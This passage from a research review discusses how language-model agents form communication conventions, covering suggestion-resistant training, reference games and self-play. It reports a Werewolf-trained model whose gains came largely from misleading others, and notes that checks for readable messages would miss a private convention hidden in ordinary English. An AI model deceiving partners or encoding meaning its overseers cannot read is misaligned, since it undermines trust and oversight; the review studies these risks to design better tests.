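where D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The last term penalises the agent for changing its answer just because someone made a suggestion. The task reward pulls the other way whenever the suggestion is useful, so the agent should learn to change its mind only when doing so improves the result. A λ₂ of 0.2 worked best. With a much smaller value the agent was too easily misled, and with a value of 1 it put consistency above solving the task.

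Nath and Krishnaswamy trained Llama 3 8B in this way and ran 100 conversations for each of two tasks. In the card puzzle, the trained agents' accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the best alternative method and 0.71 for agents that only imitated good examples. In the other task, agents used a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. Their score was the number of facts the group agreed on multiplied by the proportion that were correct. The trained agents scored 14.1, compared with 9.6 for the best alternative.

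GPT-4o, always with the same prompt, played the partner who made the suggestions, and it had also played both roles in the training conversations. The agents had therefore learned to judge one familiar adviser. Nath and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that their agents interacted only with similarly trained peers, and they leave tests with unfamiliar partners to future work. This kind of scepticism also wouldn't help in Cat and Dog, where Alice's signal is honest but Bob doesn't know her code.

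### Learning to build a convention during play

Other researchers have trained models to develop a convention with their current partner, which the coordination-friendly definition discourages. The researchers use reference games, in which one player describes a picture or an idea so that the other can pick it out from several. When the same items keep coming up, people shorten their descriptions, so "the one that looks like a dancer with a raised leg" might become "the dancer".

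*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that, without extra training, none of the language models it tested communicated more efficiently over six repetitions. After training, the messages grew shorter while accuracy improved, eventually coming close to the original models' accuracy.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) tested trained models with people. The training rewarded a model for being understood and penalized it for long messages. In games with tangrams (abstract figures made from simple shapes), messages became 29% shorter and success increased by 27%. Penalizing length alone also produced short messages, but people understood them less well.

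This result is better evidence about unfamiliar partners than the Hanabi and card-puzzle results, because the listeners were people. The trained models could start with a description that any English speaker would understand and shorten it once they shared some history with the listener. The method is therefore promising for longer interactions, but it doesn't help two players who must match on their first move.

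### Can self-play give language models private conventions?

Further training could also give a language model habits that fail with strangers. For example, the GPT-3.5 agents in Deal or No Deal learned to record their partner's share instead of their own.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained one model to play every character in a conversation. In some conversations, two characters with conflicting goals had to find a solution, and GPT-5 scored how well each of them did. In 100 conversations with its untrained version, the trained Qwen-2.5-7B scored higher, with especially large gains in seeking compromise. In a second experiment, Qwen-3-4B learned Werewolf, a game in which a few players hide their identities from the rest. With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. This improvement did not make the model a more dependable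 partner, because much of what it learned was how to mislead others.

The training broke down easily without safeguards. The models mixed languages, repeated the game's instructions and produced messages that no person would send. Jiang and colleagues began with examples of good play, used GPT-5 to withhold rewards for unnatural messages, and stopped training when too many messages failed this check. These measures keep the language readable. Lewis and colleagues' agents in 2017 needed regular practice on human dialogues for the same reason. But Jiang and colleagues' measures would not catch a private convention expressed in ordinary English, such as both copies of a model learning that "I'll take the two books" means the opposite.

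When a trained model is tested with an untrained version of itself, good results don't show that two separately trained models would understand each other, because the test partners share most of their habits. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing this by pairing language models from independent fine-tuning runs in classic two-player games. However, the players exchange two rounds of messages in those tests, which can resolve mismatches that would make them fail if they couldn't communicate.

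Self-play does not always produce private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving agents by self-play in five separate runs, then compared pairing agents from the same run with pairing agents from different runs. Success rates and driving realism were about the same. The agents were not language models, but the same comparison would be a good way to test language models.

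Practice with varied or adaptable partners may help, though the clearest numbers again come from reinforcement learning. *NestRL* (2026) trained agents with partners that adjust to them. This raised two existing methods' success rates with adaptive partners from 53% to 87% and from 35% to 92%. A language-model agent reached 89% without this training. When the partners also differed in their abilities, the language-model agent succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 77% for the NestRL agent. Knowledge from human text was thus a good substitute for practice only in the simpler setting. These results don't show whether practice with varied partners would stop a language model from developing a private convention.

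Researchers could make that comparison by training, say, ten copies of a model separately on a silent game with several equally good conventions. Some copies would practise only with themselves, some with copies from other runs, and some with models from several companies, all for the same number of games. The researchers would then pair every copy with every other and put the average scores in a grid. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses a similar grid to identify conventions, which it defines as groups of strategies that work well together. High scores within groups and low scores between them would reveal private conventions.

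The test also needs partners that started from a different model. Suppose all ten copies began with a slight preference for "on means cat", and self-play turned it into a fixed rule. They would score a perfect 10 with each other, and the grid would show no problem. But another company's model that had learned "on means dog" would lose 10 points with every one of them. Each trained agent should also play with people and with models from a company that took no part in the training, and the researchers should compare those scores with the model's scores before training. If self-play raised the score with copies but lowered it with these outsiders, while practice with several companies' models raised both, that would be strong evidence that self-play creates private conventions and that varied partners prevent them.
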